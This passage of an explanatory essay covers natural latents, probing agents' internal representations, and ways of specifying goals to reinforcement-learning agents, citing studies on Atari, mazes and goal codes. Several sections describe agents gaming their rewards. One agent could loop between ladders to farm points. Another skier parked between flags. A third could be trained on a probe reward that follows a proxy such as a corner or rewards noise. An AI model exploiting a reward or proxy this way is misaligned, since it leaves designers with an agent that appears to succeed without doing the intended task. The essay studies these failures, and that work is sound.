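2. Each latent accounts for everything the observations have in common. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
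3. Either observation alone reveals Alice's latent, so H(Λᴬ | X₁) = H(Λᴬ | X₂) = 0.

A latent that meets the last two conditions is a natural latent. If the first two conditions hold, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if the third also holds. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, one can work out the temperature from either of two distant regions, and it is all they have in common.

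Anything shared by X₁ and X₂ must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent Λᴬ is shared because X₁ and X₂ each reveal it. The third condition is necessary because Bob's latent could be a copy of either X₁ or X₂, and Alice's latent is a function of each copy only if each observation reveals it. The theorem is also robust to small errors in the conditions.

Suppose a ball crosses a plain screen in a straight line. Let X₁ be frames 1 and 2, and X₂ be frames 3 and 4. Either pair reveals the ball's whole path, and the pairs have nothing else in common, so the path is a natural latent. Any model that fully explains how the pairs are related must contain it. If X₁ and X₂ are single frames, this is no longer guaranteed, because one frame doesn't show the ball's speed.

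This may not help in practice. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that natural latents don't always exist. Many things people care about also fail the third condition. For example, a video of the vault doesn't reveal whether the diamond is a fake, which is what the owner wanted to know.

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where an AI does part of its thinking in ways that have no short explanation. The ball's path could be a function of Bob's latent, but one too complicated for a probe to learn.

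For game-playing agents, the first condition is probably the biggest obstacle. The theorem gives no guarantee about model-free agents, MuZero or DreamerV3. A model-free agent doesn't predict the screen, and MuZero only has to predict moves, values and rewards. DreamerV3 is trained to predict the screen, but its predictions didn't agree with the game in Pong, where the ball vanished from its frames.

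A game experiment can test the hypothesis that real networks come close enough to the theorem's conditions for translation to be easy, though it can't refute the theorem itself. Researchers would train networks with different designs on the same recordings and keep those that predict the ball equally well, even after moves a good player wouldn't make. They would then measure how many labelled frames a simple probe needs to recover the ball's path from each network. The results would support the hypothesis if a few frames were enough for every network and the probes still worked after a change to the game. They would count against it if some networks needed a huge number of labels or a very complicated probe. A network that loses track of the ball is no evidence either way, because it doesn't meet the first condition.

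The evidence so far is mixed. Seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar features of the board. But KataGo, which judges the safety of groups well enough to beat any human in normal play, misjudges groups that form loops.

Designers who can't wait for an answer can give the agent the objects they think matter as input, reward it for what a probe finds in its activations, or supply a code for the goal.

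### Giving the agent the designer's objects

The readable Pong agent in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* is a concept-bottleneck agent, which means all its information must pass through variables that people can understand. One component turns the screen into a list of objects with positions and other properties. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose moves from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree.

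Because the variables have names, a designer can write rewards in terms of them. The extra reward is a weighted sum

R = Σ αg · g

where each g is a relation, such as the distance between the player and the ball, and α is positive for relations the designer wants to increase and negative for ones to decrease.

In Kangaroo, the researchers added a reward to make the agent climb to the joey instead of staying to punch monkeys, and the agent then completed the level. The paper describes this reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the code in its appendix never uses the joey's position. The code instead rewards the usual route to the joey, with points for moving right on some floors and left on others, and a fifth of a point for each pixel climbed.

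This reward is a stand-in for reaching the joey, written by a person in readable variables. If the joey were somewhere else, the reward would still lead the agent to the old location. Suppose a level had ladders at both ends of two neighbouring floors. An agent could walk 100 pixels right on the lower floor, climb 48 pixels, walk 100 pixels left on the upper floor and climb back down. The climb and descent cancel out, so each lap would earn 200 points, and the agent could repeat it indefinitely.

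In the game Skiing, researchers wanted the agent to ski between pairs of flags and rewarded it according to its horizontal distance from each flag. The agent stopped between two flags and stayed there. The researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

Object inputs can help an agent learn. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents for the Atari game Frostbite extra images marking where each type of object was. After training on the equivalent of seven days of human play, they averaged 14,277 points, versus 9,748 for agents given only the screen. Agents given only the object images did about as well, at 14,698. Blanking the images for the player, the ice floes or the igloo ruined their play. Blanking the image for edible fish raised the median score of the agents without the screen, perhaps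 because fish earn points but distract from finishing the level.

The form in which agents receive the objects matters too. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares positions on the screen with positions relative to one chosen object, the anchor, usually the player's character. In the relative form, the network receives an object's position p as p − p₀, where p₀ is the anchor's position. The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them without retraining on two kinds of altered game. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a typical human scores 1.

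| What the agent receives | Score | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss when the game changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Objects, screen positions, simple network | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Objects, relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Objects, screen positions, transformer | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Objects, relative positions, transformer | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

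The result for shifted pictures follows from arithmetic, since moving everything by the same amount leaves p − p₀ unchanged, so the other gains are more informative. Agents given every object's screen position did worse than agents that had to find the objects in the pixels. This fits the theory that the best move often depends on direction and distance, so an agent given the designer's coordinates has to do extra work. But a few games account for much of the transformer's gain, and the screen-based agents were nearly as robust to changes in the game.

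Someone also has to choose the right anchor for relative positions. In a simple chasing game, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode with the player as the anchor, 20.7 times with the target as the anchor, and 0.7 times with an irrelevant moving object as the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues chose each anchor by hand and assumed that the program that finds the objects makes no mistakes.

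Giving an agent variables that people define avoids the problem of recoding, but the agent can still rely on a stand-in for the variable that matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained Pong agents on a list of objects. These agents scored 21, the maximum, in the normal game, but −21 when the opponent's paddle stopped moving after each return. Agents that received the picture with everything but the objects blacked out scored 20 in the same test. The agents trained on the list had therefore relied on the wrong object, even though the list was correct.

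A missing variable can be just as harmful. In the same study, some agents played River Raid, a game about flying along a river, with everything but the objects blacked out, which hid the river. They scored about 7,900 in the normal game, the same as agents that saw the full screen. When the researchers straightened the river, agents that saw the full screen scored about 6,700, but those that couldn't see the river scored about 2,900. The river mattered, but the designers had left it off their list of objects, and the omission didn't show up in the normal scores.

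### Rewarding what a probe reads

If an agent has a variable for the key, a designer could train a probe to detect it and use the probe's output as a reward. But the probe might be detecting something else.

Suppose the reward is meant to be the agent's nearness to the key. A researcher fits a probe on levels where the key is usually close to the top right corner. Let K be nearness to the key and C nearness to the corner, both in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.95. The network computes C exactly, but its record of K contains noise as large as the variation in K itself. The probe therefore receives a₁ = K + noise and a₂ = C, and the best weights satisfy

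2w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 1
0.95w₁ + w₂ = 0.95

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.09 and w₂ ≈ 0.87, with an R² of 0.91. By the usual standards this is a good probe for nearness to the key, but the probe depends almost entirely on the corner.

If the key is in the bottom left corner, K might be 1.5 and C −1.5 when the agent stands on it, so the probe's average reading would be 0.09 × 1.5 − 0.87 × 1.5 ≈ −1.17. The reading in the empty top right corner would be +1.17. An agent trained on this reward would learn to avoid the key, even though its activations contain the key's location.

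If the researcher refits the probe on levels where K and C are uncorrelated, the weights become 0.5 and 0. R² falls to 0.5 because the corner no longer helps the probe predict K, and only the noise limits its accuracy. The refitted probe makes a much better reward despite its much lower R².

Random errors are a problem even without a stand-in. Suppose a probe should read 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among 10,000 different screens where the agent doesn't have the key, about four will read above 1. These errors hardly affect the probe's accuracy, but an agent trained to get the highest reading is rewarded for finding them.

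If the probe reads the network that is being trained, training can raise the probe's reading by changing the activations, even if the agent stands still. Attaching the probe to a frozen copy of the network prevents this, but the frozen copy can't learn to recognise anything new.

The evidence that policies exploit learned goal detectors in games is mostly indirect, such as the Seaquest networks that predicted reward mainly from the score display. The skier that stopped between the flags exploited a hand-written reward based on accurate positions. A reward based on a learned probe can be exploited in the same way, and the probe adds its own errors. The studies that probed the Sokoban agent and the Capture the Flag players never used the probes' outputs as a reward, so they can't show how quickly an agent would find those errors.

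This approach can handle recoding if the probe is flexible enough, and it can be checked on new levels using labels from the game's memory. It fails if the probe follows a stand-in for the key, if the network mixes the key with the gem so that both raise the reading, or if the network has no variable for the key.

### Supplying a code for the goal

A designer can also train one agent to reach many goals and tell it which one to pursue with a list of numbers, called the goal code. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better code produces a better agent. The tests used simulated mazes in which a moving point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid had to reach a given place. The agents learned from a fixed set of recordings.

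The code describes a goal g by how far it is from a set of landmarks a₁ to a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

where d is the length of the shortest path. With a distance from every state, such a code provably contains everything an agent needs to know about a goal to act perfectly. Normally a network has to estimate the distances. Sakib and colleagues calculated them exactly from the maze, using up to 256 landmarks, and left the rest of the training unchanged.

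The exact code made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons. It raised the success rate in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 points, and lowered it in one, by 8.2 points. Some comparisons used as few as two training runs for each code, so they could have missed moderate effects.

The researchers then replaced the distances with a random code, a different list of random numbers for each cell of the maze. In the large maze for the four-legged robot, agents trained with one method succeeded 31.9% of the time with the random code, 30.0% with the exact code and 32.2% with the learned one. The agents apparently used the code only to tell goals apart, and learned from the recordings how to reach each one.

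The same kind of random code helped when it described the agent's own position, with success 39.6 points higher than when it described the goal. Adding waves of different lengths calculated from the agent's coordinates worked even better, with 83.9% success, and doesn't require a map. The researchers don't know exactly why this works, and it didn't help in tasks that involve handling objects or in the mazes where the agent was only a moving point.

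These goals are places, which the designer can specify exactly. For a goal such as "fetch the key", the agent has to learn from its training that the code refers to keys. If every recording with the code for "key" ends in the top right corner, the agent can learn that the code means the corner. A more precise code won't correct this, and neither will an English word. The language model that received its goal in a prompt could follow the word "goal" well enough to navigate, but it often went out of its way for a useless key.

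A goal code is therefore as vulnerable to stand-ins as an ordinary reward. It also can't make up for a variable that the agent lacks. An agent that can't tell flowers from floor couldn't act on a code for the flower bed, even if its owner made that code unmistakable.
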